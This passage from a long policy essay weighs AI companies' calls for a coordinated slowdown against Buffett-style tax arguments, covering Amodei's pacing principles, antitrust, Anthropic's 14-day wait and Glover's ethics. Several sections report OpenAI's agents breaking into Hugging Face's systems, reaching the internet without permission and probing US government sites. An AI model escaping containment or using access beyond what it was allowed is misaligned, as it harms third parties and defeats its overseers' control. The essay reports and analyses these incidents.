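3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to make other companies do the same. This step lets outsiders inspect what a company is doing, but it does not limit its speed. Amodei offered to slow down only in the second and third steps, which need the cooperation of rivals and governments.

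The inspection still has some value, because rivals can't otherwise tell what Anthropic is training in private. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. But they can reassure Anthropic about its rivals only if the rivals let them in too.

Amodei acknowledged that the second step has a limit, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. If that lead were nine months, the companies could together delay the most capable AI by at most nine months without falling behind. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, which would then require China to slow down too.

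He ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. A general slowdown or a pause would be the hardest.

The heads of three rival companies responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed work.

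Musk's and Hassabis's replies committed their companies to nothing. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that it didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and he accepted that safety work had significant costs. He also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is hard to reconcile with using competition as a complete excuse.

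### Sacks tells them to go ahead

David Sacks answered late the same night. He chaired President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and had been the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". Sacks said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. He also questioned whether METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent.

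Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down by themselves, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. He also suggested that the call for a slowdown might be an election stunt.

Much of this argument repeats what Senator Cornyn and others had told Buffett, that he was free to send the Treasury a cheque. It has the same weakness, because even a company that sincerely would slow down if its rivals did will keep going when they don't. Sacks therefore could not "know" that the companies were pretending just because they hadn't slowed down.

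His reply also conflicts with another of his arguments. According to Berkowitz, Sacks spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries with no such worries catch up. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar point four days earlier, when Axios quoted him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If they were right about China, rivals would undo part of the benefit of one company slowing down alone, which is the reason the companies gave for not doing so. Cornyn's reply to Buffett had no such conflict, because he never suggested that a voluntary payment would help China.

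Sacks did have one reason for suspicion that Buffett's critics lacked. Buffett wanted nothing in return for supporting a tax that would cost him money, but the AI companies asked for permission to coordinate, which could be worth a lot to them. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less on competing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had a similar worry. Huamani and Chan quoted his response to Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The best answer to both men would be a narrow waiver that covered only safety and left the government to supervise the talks.

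### Safety as a manufacturer's ordinary duty

Sacks also made a claim that had no counterpart in the dispute over Buffett. In an interview summarised in the Chinese business news report *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* (华尔街见闻), he said that companies have a basic responsibility to make their products safe, reliable and predictable, so they should not offer to do so in exchange for exemptions from antitrust or liability law.

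Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the heads of two other companies took a similar view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every AI company had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and "the ability to take its own actions to ensure that happens". He also said that companies already faced significant liability for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI models run on, said that each company should pace itself until it was confident in its product, and that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

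If safety is an ordinary duty, what rivals do matters much less. A carmaker whose brakes don't work must not sell the car, even if its competitors are selling cars with bad brakes. One of Neil Buchanan's readers compared Buffett to a supporter of drink-driving laws who drives drunk. The comparison fits a company that releases a model it believes to be dangerous, though it failed for taxes.

This argument implies more than Sacks intended. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", so he presumably thought the companies could do their duty without slowing down much. But someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger would conclude that they have to stop, since a carmaker could not defend selling a car by saying that it was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for the brakes.

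The duty also doesn't mean rules are unnecessary. Carmakers have a duty to make safe cars, but governments still set standards for brakes. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by whether planes arrive on time without crashing. Airlines have a strong commercial interest in avoiding crashes, but they also follow some of the strictest safety rules of any industry.

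Zuckerberg and Sacks both relied on liability to supply the incentive. Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and releasing its next model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss from lawsuits is at most $1 billion. A delay that removed the risk at a cost of $3 billion would be well worth it for the public but not for the shareholders. From 9 December, new European rules treat software as a product whose maker is liable even if nobody proves carelessness. That makes it easier for victims to win but doesn't increase what a bankrupt company can pay.

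A manufacturer's duty also mainly concerns its own products, while part of Amodei's worry was about the speed of the whole industry, which no single company can set by itself. Even if every new model were safe to use, the models' combined effects might come faster than governments and other institutions could adapt.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

When Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, he did not address the antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to delay its next model by a year, but if five competitors agree to the same delay, their customers lose the benefit of competition between them, and a court may find the agreement illegal.

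Good intentions are not necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous designs, but the Court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a rather similar argument about speed. This is why Amodei wanted a government waiver, and why his essay called some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging".

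On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

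Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because companies can reach the same conclusion independently, and the plaintiffs need to show that these companies made an agreement. Altman's comment about not waiting could mean only that OpenAI would do its own safety work. But in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, he suggested that a coordinated industry plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against such plans.

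Meanwhile, politicians were giving the companies conflicting advice. On 3 September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers had called on them to work together on pacing, but Sacks wanted them to slow down without a waiver.

No antitrust law stops fifty billionaires who support a tax from signing a conditional contract like the one Nozick proposed. AI companies might need the government's permission to sign a similar contract. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for them not to make a joint promise, but it gives a single company no reason to avoid slowing down alone.

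### The White House accord and the share offering

On 29 September leading companies joined a voluntary accord at the White House. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* named Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI among those that pledged to take steps "to build a positive future". A company that broke its pledge would face public criticism but no legal penalty, and the accord did not apply to companies that had not joined.

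Self-policing is close to what Zuckerberg and Huang had been recommending, and Nvidia could join the accord even though Huang opposed both a coordinated slowdown and new laws. Amodei's second step instead called for common limits on the rate of progress. The accord evidently did not satisfy him or Altman, because two months later both were again calling for limits on the whole industry.

Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, objected that Anthropic had not delayed its initial public offering. OpenAI had delayed its own in September, when Altman announced that the company would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

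A company can sell shares while slowing its model training. But two of the usual excuses don't answer Karpf's objection. Anthropic needed no antitrust waiver to postpone its offering, and no rival could have undone the postponement by selling more shares. The offering also brought in thousands of new owners who may resist a costly slowdown later. Anthropic could reply that it needed the money to stay at the frontier, where it thinks it does the most good. That is a reason to raise money at some point, but it doesn't explain why the sale couldn't wait while the company was calling for everyone to slow down.

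### Offers to stop if others stop

Buffett made his support for higher taxes easier to test by promising to match payments from particular people. An AI company could do the same by naming the rivals whose restraint it would match. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments that come close to this in different ways.

| Source of the commitment | What the company would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
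| Anthropic's policy since February | Match its competitors' strong safeguards, and delay if it must | Strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has them |
| Pachocki, September | Withhold further scaling | "As needed" |
| Amodei, September | Admit outside evaluators | None |
| Altman, September | Admit outside evaluators | None stated |
| Amodei, November | Stop | He comes to believe that AI can't be built safely |

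No company names a rival in these commitments. Only Anthropic's policy depends on what competitors do, and one careless competitor is enough to release the company from that promise. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came closer to an open offer in early September. He wrote that OpenAI supported working with other frontier developers, with or without the government, and would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". But supporting talks about when to stop is not a promise to stop if the others do.

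A more testable offer might be for Anthropic to train nothing more capable than its current best model for six months, provided that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta promised the same by a fixed date and let evaluators check. If any refused, Anthropic would lose nothing and everyone would know which had refused. If all four accepted and Anthropic carried on anyway, Sacks would have the proof of insincerity that he claimed he would get if it failed to stop alone.

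Which companies the offer named would matter a lot. Zuckerberg had already distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown, so an offer that depended on Meta would probably fail, and an insincere company could make it with little risk of having to slow down. An offer that left Meta out would be a better test, since the heads of the other three had all endorsed Amodei's essay, but it would also be riskier. If Meta were eight months behind, the others could stop for six months and still be ahead, but if it were only two months behind, it would take the lead.

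Such an offer could also bring another lawsuit, because American regulators sometimes treat a public invitation to competitors to hold back as an invitation to collude. A company could reduce that risk by instead asking the government to impose the same six-month limit on all five companies, and promising in advance not to challenge it in court.

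## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer wait it wants made law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start doing part of what he wants the law to require of every frontier developer. This is similar to a rich campaigner paying part of a proposed tax before Parliament has voted on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's actions "first steps" towards voluntarily following his proposals. In his September essay, he had committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators, which does not by itself slow anything down.

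### Five principles for a law

Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants a law that slows it, but only for companies at or near the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the five principles and lists most of what Anthropic now does alone. Some of Anthropic's steps match the principles better than others.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
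|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Has promised a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block releases and internal training | Lets the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices |
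| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who check that safety practices are adequate and work as described | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models |

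The model for the third principle is bank supervision, in which officials work inside the banks they oversee. METR's review of Anthropic is an early example of what outsiders may publish. Its researchers examined the company's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a year with a six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 21 months at the old speed.

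Amodei also answers one of David Sacks's accusations, that the companies wanted an approval process to displace product liability. He wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

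### What happens during the wait

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the new model immediately, and everyone else can keep using older models. Capability research continues during the wait, but more slowly than it would with the new model.

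How much the wait slows Anthropic depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the new model would double the speed, 14 days of work with the old model would take only 7 with the new one, so the company loses 7 days. If the new model were only 10 percent faster, the company would lose little more than a day, and if it were ten times faster, nearly 13. The wait therefore delays the company more as AI does more of the work of developing AI. This fits Amodei's aim of preventing what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to AI writing code that filters data, which companies have had it do for several years.

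The six-week delay moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January, and Anthropic will move it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security teams.

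Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects the 14-day wait to put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic repeats it for every model. His estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the security work the training delay allowed is more valuable than the time it gains.

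### Fourteen days out of sixty or ninety

Anthropic's 14-day wait is about 23 percent of a 60-day wait and 16 percent of a 90-day one. Cohen's question then becomes why Anthropic doesn't wait longer. If the professor who supported a £45,000 tax gave the same fractions of it, she would give £10,500 or £7,000 a year. That is much more than the £1,500 she gave before, but she would still need a reason for keeping the rest.

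The drawbacks of each day of waiting don't by themselves justify stopping at 14 days. If every day has the same drawbacks and does the same good, anyone who thinks the 14th day is worth it should think so of the 15th and the 60th. The benefit doesn't seem to tail off either. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait is roughly a fifth as long and produces roughly a fifth of the delay, so a case for stopping there has to show that the later days have greater drawbacks.

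Waiting could use up a company's lead over its rivals. According to Amodei, only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. The wait recurs with each new model. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and AI does nearly all of its research, so that each day of waiting shortens its lead by almost a day. Over six models, waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days and leave it barely ahead. With waits of 60 days, it would lose the lead during the second one. A law that bound all the American companies would leave their order unchanged, which is a good reason to accept a longer wait under a law than alone. But six waits of 60 days add up to almost a year, so waiting under the law could still use up the whole American lead over China unless China slowed down too.

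This argument justifies a limit on the total time Anthropic gives up, but not a 14-day limit on the next wait. With a three-month lead, the company could wait 60 days once, still be a month ahead, and then decide what to do about the model after that. The argument also assumes Anthropic has to stay in front to do any good, but Amodei concedes in his essay that Anthropic's good example would have some influence even if it were not in the lead.

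A better justification is that the wait is a trial, since Amodei called it an experiment. Nobody knows how well a company can keep a new model out of capability research while its safety researchers are using it, or whether some of their results will help make the next model more capable anyway. Lawmakers would want to know this before they imposed such a wait on everyone, and Lifland thinks the practice is useful in itself. By contrast, the Treasury would learn nothing about how to collect extra tax if one more professor paid it voluntarily. A trial can also reasonably be smaller than the scheme it tests. But fourteen days may be too short to show how staff would behave under a three-month wait, when they would be much more tempted to find ways around it.

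The trial justification is also temporary. Anthropic should know after two or three models whether the rule works, and will then need another reason to stay at 14 days. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait over time, which is not a promise to do so.

### Too short, or the wrong race

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI is six generations of Claude away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then delay a probable catastrophe by only 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei to a man driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who proposes to slow down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and that the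 driver ought to stop.

Häggström says his calculation is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that nobody makes progress during the waits. But a complete stop would directly gain only as much time as Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival, and a three-month lead is about as long as his 84 days. The case for stopping therefore depends mostly on whether it would persuade governments and rivals to stop as well.

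Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay that, whatever competitors do. Amodei could accept this principle but deny that it applies to him, because he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". They disagree mainly about how dangerous Anthropic's work is. Häggström is accusing Amodei of failing in a duty, which doesn't require doubting his sincerity.

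Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the essay, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. The idea is that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, a company that acts alone can also lead others to do more, as when donors to the Munich opera gave more after hearing about someone else's large gift.

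Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers Anthropic's own standard, the "top" in the phrase, "still woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think this is a good exchange. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, though he thinks liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

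His complaint about the standard matters for the wait, because rivals who copy the wait may well copy its length. The industry would be safer if every company waited 14 days than if none did, but a shared 14-day wait could also give companies an argument against a law requiring 60.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused some of its work without waiting for other companies, for more than 14 days in total. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused training for two weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). In early August, it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security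 requirements, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both events as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

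In September another of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission. The company stopped running its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

These pauses are part of a manufacturer's ordinary duty, like repairing faulty brakes, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a general limit on how fast it develops AI. Anthropic's training delay is closer to paying a tax before the law requires it, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

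OpenAI, however, paused training for two weeks in the summer and still released Astra at the start of September. A frontier developer can evidently pause for that long and remain competitive, which makes it harder for Anthropic's rivals to argue that a 14-day wait would set them back too far.

### What part payment shows about sincerity

Most of the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiments gave nothing or almost nothing when the others gave nothing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, about a fifth as long as the one it wants made law for everyone, without asking any rival to go first. This is better evidence of sincerity than Buffett's tax returns or a signed statement.

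The steps are better evidence of sincerity the more Anthropic gives up by taking them, since an insincere company would also make a small gesture to help its reputation. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the steps as a disaster. The 14-day wait may be the smallest sacrifice. Holding back new models from customers and moving senior researchers off capabilities are more convincing, because the company gives up sales and progress.

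The evidence is weaker on whether Anthropic would accept the other 46 to 76 days. Anthropic could make its willingness easier to test by promising, if its lawyers allowed it, to wait 60 days once named rivals did the same. Embedded evaluators could check such a promise fairly easily, because the wait starts when a company finishes training a model and forbids one kind of use.

No single company can carry out other parts of the proposed law alone. Anthropic can let METR test a model, but METR can't forbid the model's release the way a government agency could under the second principle. Anthropic also calls its steps experiments, so it can end them whenever it likes, and it has already withdrawn a firmer promise to pause. Amodei himself warned that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye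 oversight* (Stanton, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Congress may take up such proposals after Democrats gain control of both houses in January, but Stanton expects the White House to be unenthusiastic. In September Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". If he vetoes a bill, Anthropic may have to decide whether to lengthen its wait when no law is likely for years.

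## Which parts of the tax argument hold for AI developers

An AI company that wants a law before it slows down is making much the same argument as Buffett, who wanted a law before he paid more tax. The company's position is easier to defend than Buffett's in some ways and harder in others.

| Feature | Rich supporter of a higher tax | Parent who would ban private schools | Frontier developer that wants binding limits |
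|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by acting alone | Real, but small beside the whole problem | Depends on who takes the empty desk | Anything from very large to none, depending on the company's lead |
| Number of parties | Hundreds of thousands | Many thousands | A handful |
| Ground lost to rivals | Little | Perhaps the child's university place | Customers, researchers and influence |
| Promise to act alone | None from Buffett | Usually none | Anthropic made one and withdrew it |
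| Legality of a joint promise | Legal | Legal | Doubtful without the government's permission |
| Whether others can check | Only if the donor publishes the records | Easily | Releases easily, private training only with inspectors |
| Influence over the rule | A vote, donations and newspaper articles | A vote | Meets lawmakers regularly and drafts bills for them |

The rivalry and the legal risk support the companies' case for continuing to race. The small number of companies weakens that case, because each one's conduct matters more. Their influence over the rule weakens it too, since a company can't blame the lack of a law that its own lobbyists are blocking. A company that keeps building more capable models may also create a danger that would not otherwise exist, whereas a rich person who gives nothing is withholding help.

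### A drop in the ocean

Rich people often say that anything they gave would be too little to matter, while companies more often say that if they stopped, someone else would carry on. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished these two excuses in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003).

Glover thinks the first excuse often rests on an illusion of scale. One donor can't end world hunger, but if her money saves one life, that life matters just as much even though she can't save millions of others. Cohen gave rich egalitarians much the same answer.

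Sometimes, though, each person's effect really is tiny. Glover's example is someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage and so lengthens everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. To show that such effects still count, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so they return and each takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits still take all the food. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

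The principle is hardly needed for a frontier developer. If five companies do most of the work at the frontier, each does about a fifth of it. The excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter was already weak for the professor with £45,000 to spare, so a leading AI company can't plausibly use it and can only argue that the work would get done without it.

### Someone else will do it

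Glover's example of this second excuse is a scientist offered a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that if this justifies taking the job, it also justifies working as a hired killer or a torturer, because somebody else can always be found for those jobs too.

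Glover can't dismiss the excuse here as most people would, because he thinks we should judge actions mainly by their consequences, and these may be the same whoever takes the job. He also rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the answer depends on how fully we describe "that". If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if scientists took such jobs only when an equally able person would otherwise have taken them, the result would be no worse than if they had all refused. Ignoring how others will react can also be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off that asked only what would happen if everyone disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

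His own reply is that the excuse usually overlooks side effects, and most of those he lists apply to AI companies:

- The scientist could do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him probably wouldn't have. An AI company that slows down can likewise move its best researchers to safety work.
- A refusal on principle may change what colleagues think of the work. Glover says this matters little for an obscure scientist but would have mattered a great deal for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to Russell.
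- A scientist who takes the job can still campaign against chemical weapons, but people will think him a hypocrite and the campaign will suffer. AI companies pay this price whenever they call for limits and someone tells them to go first.
- Small changes can feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals. One company's slowdown might start one by making its rivals less afraid to slow down, though he warns that nobody can say in advance where a spiral begins.

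Glover accepts that the excuse sometimes works, for example if his scientist has no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work. A frontier developer has a lot of influence and many other uses for its money and staff.

Glover also considers fairness. A man who stops pushing a car is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, but someone who doesn't bother to vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that shirking can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. That dispute doesn't affect the case of AI companies, because a company that races ahead while others hold back burdens them by taking their customers and researchers. Fairness therefore gives each company a stronger reason to slow down once some of the others have slowed down.

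Some people would refuse to build dangerous AI whatever others did. Glover calls this kind of refusal the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks that others may suffer as a result. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Glover thinks that a traveller who let nineteen more people die to preserve his integrity would be caring too much about his own virtue.

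A company that stays in the race because its rivals are more careless is claiming to be in the traveller's position. But unlike the traveller, who knows exactly what the soldiers will do, the company is guessing about its rivals. It also makes money if it guesses that they are careless, whereas the traveller has no financial interest in shooting.

### How much would rivals undo?

"Someone else will do it" is a claim about the offset, r, the fraction of the good that others undo. In the common fund, one person's payment left the group better off if r was below two thirds.

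For a company in the lead, r is zero until its rivals catch up and then rises. The table treats each pause as one payment into the fund and assumes rivals keep their old speed.

| Company's lead | Length of pause | Delay to the frontier | r | Gain or loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 0 | +20 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 months | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 months | 12 months | 3 months | 0.75 | −2.5 |
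| None | Any | None | 1 | −10 |

So a company can have a good excuse for not pausing for a year but a bad one for not pausing for a month. Companies that aren't in the lead have the best excuse, at least when the concern is how fast the frontier advances.

The fund's three-to-one ratio of benefit to cost is only an illustration, but the ratio matters as much as r. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might say that a delay does a hundred times as much good as harm. By that estimate, a lone pause is worthwhile if r is below 0.99. Someone who thinks the danger is slight may reject even a pause that rivals can't offset. So two people can agree about how fast rivals would catch up and still disagree about pausing.

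The length of these leads is uncertain. Amodei estimates that the gaps between American companies are a few months and that America leads China by six to twelve months. One recent example fits the first estimate. Axios reported that on 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By the summer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the US government was worried enough about hacking to intervene over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. This suggests OpenAI was roughly three months behind in this area, though the two models may not have been equally capable.

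Meta implies that the lead over China is much shorter. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026), a comparison of five companies' policy statements by Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, reports Meta's view that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the United States' lead. Meta was arguing against government review before release, and Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, so both had a reason to prefer their own figures. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer and still released a much stronger model in September, which supports Amodei a little.

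One AI company's restraint can make a difference even if its rivals carry on. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks people overrate the importance of any one company. In *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, an episode of the University of Chicago business school's podcast Capitalisn't, he said that even perfect behaviour by OpenAI would not stop anyone else from developing AI, because the market is "a free-for-all". But the number of AI models isn't fixed, so rivals who would have carried on anyway won't necessarily build an extra one if OpenAI doesn't build its own. Glover's scientist is in a different position, because he can say that somebody else will fill the one job he refuses.

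Whether this matters depends on the kind of danger. Suppose the leading company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 3 percent chance. If each model is dangerous on its own, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the total risk is about 5 percent. The leader can cut it to 3 percent by not building its model, and r is zero.

Suppose all the danger comes from whichever model first reaches some level, such as the ability to design its own successors. If the leader drops out, the rival's 3 percent risk replaces the leader's 2 percent, so r is 1.5 and the leader's restraint does harm. But if the rival then feels less hurried and reduces its risk to 1 percent, r is only 0.5 and the restraint helps.

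An AI company can prevent a good deal of the danger in the race by itself, whatever its rivals do. For example, a careless rival gives a company no excuse for containing its own agents badly, because the rival won't let those agents escape if the company doesn't. AI companies usually describe the race as if rivals would cause all the danger anyway, which supports the case for continuing.

A taxpayer can seldom use the excuse that "someone else will do it." Nobody else will pay the Treasury an extra $5 million on Buffett's behalf, and nobody will ask for $5 million back if he pays it. So the excuse is much better for AI companies, but only for long pauses and for dangers that depend on who develops the technology first.

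### What companies do when a bill arrives

A spring 2026 column in the Financial Times, *AI companies are just companies*, argued that corporations pay for the harm they do to others only when someone forces them to. If so, nobody should expect AI companies to slow down much on their own, and telling them to is as pointless as telling Buffett to write a cheque. But a company that pays only when forced also has a motive to stop anyone from forcing it, so its lobbying is much better evidence of what it wants than its failure to act alone.

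If a company says "we'll slow down if everyone has to," a law that binds all its main rivals meets that condition. The company can't then oppose the law by arguing that it would fall behind them. A hockey player who goes without a helmet may sincerely want a rule requiring helmets, but he probably doesn't if he also pays someone to defeat the rule.

He could still object to a badly written rule, and AI companies often make this kind of objection. An early example was their response to California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down in an emergency and give "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million of damage. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) that none of the major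 AI companies supported the bill, although their leaders had been calling for regulation.

Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI did too, saying that the federal government should deal with such serious risks. Microsoft, which had proposed a year earlier that the government license powerful models, was officially neutral and also preferred a national law. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators let developers write their own safety plans and made them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

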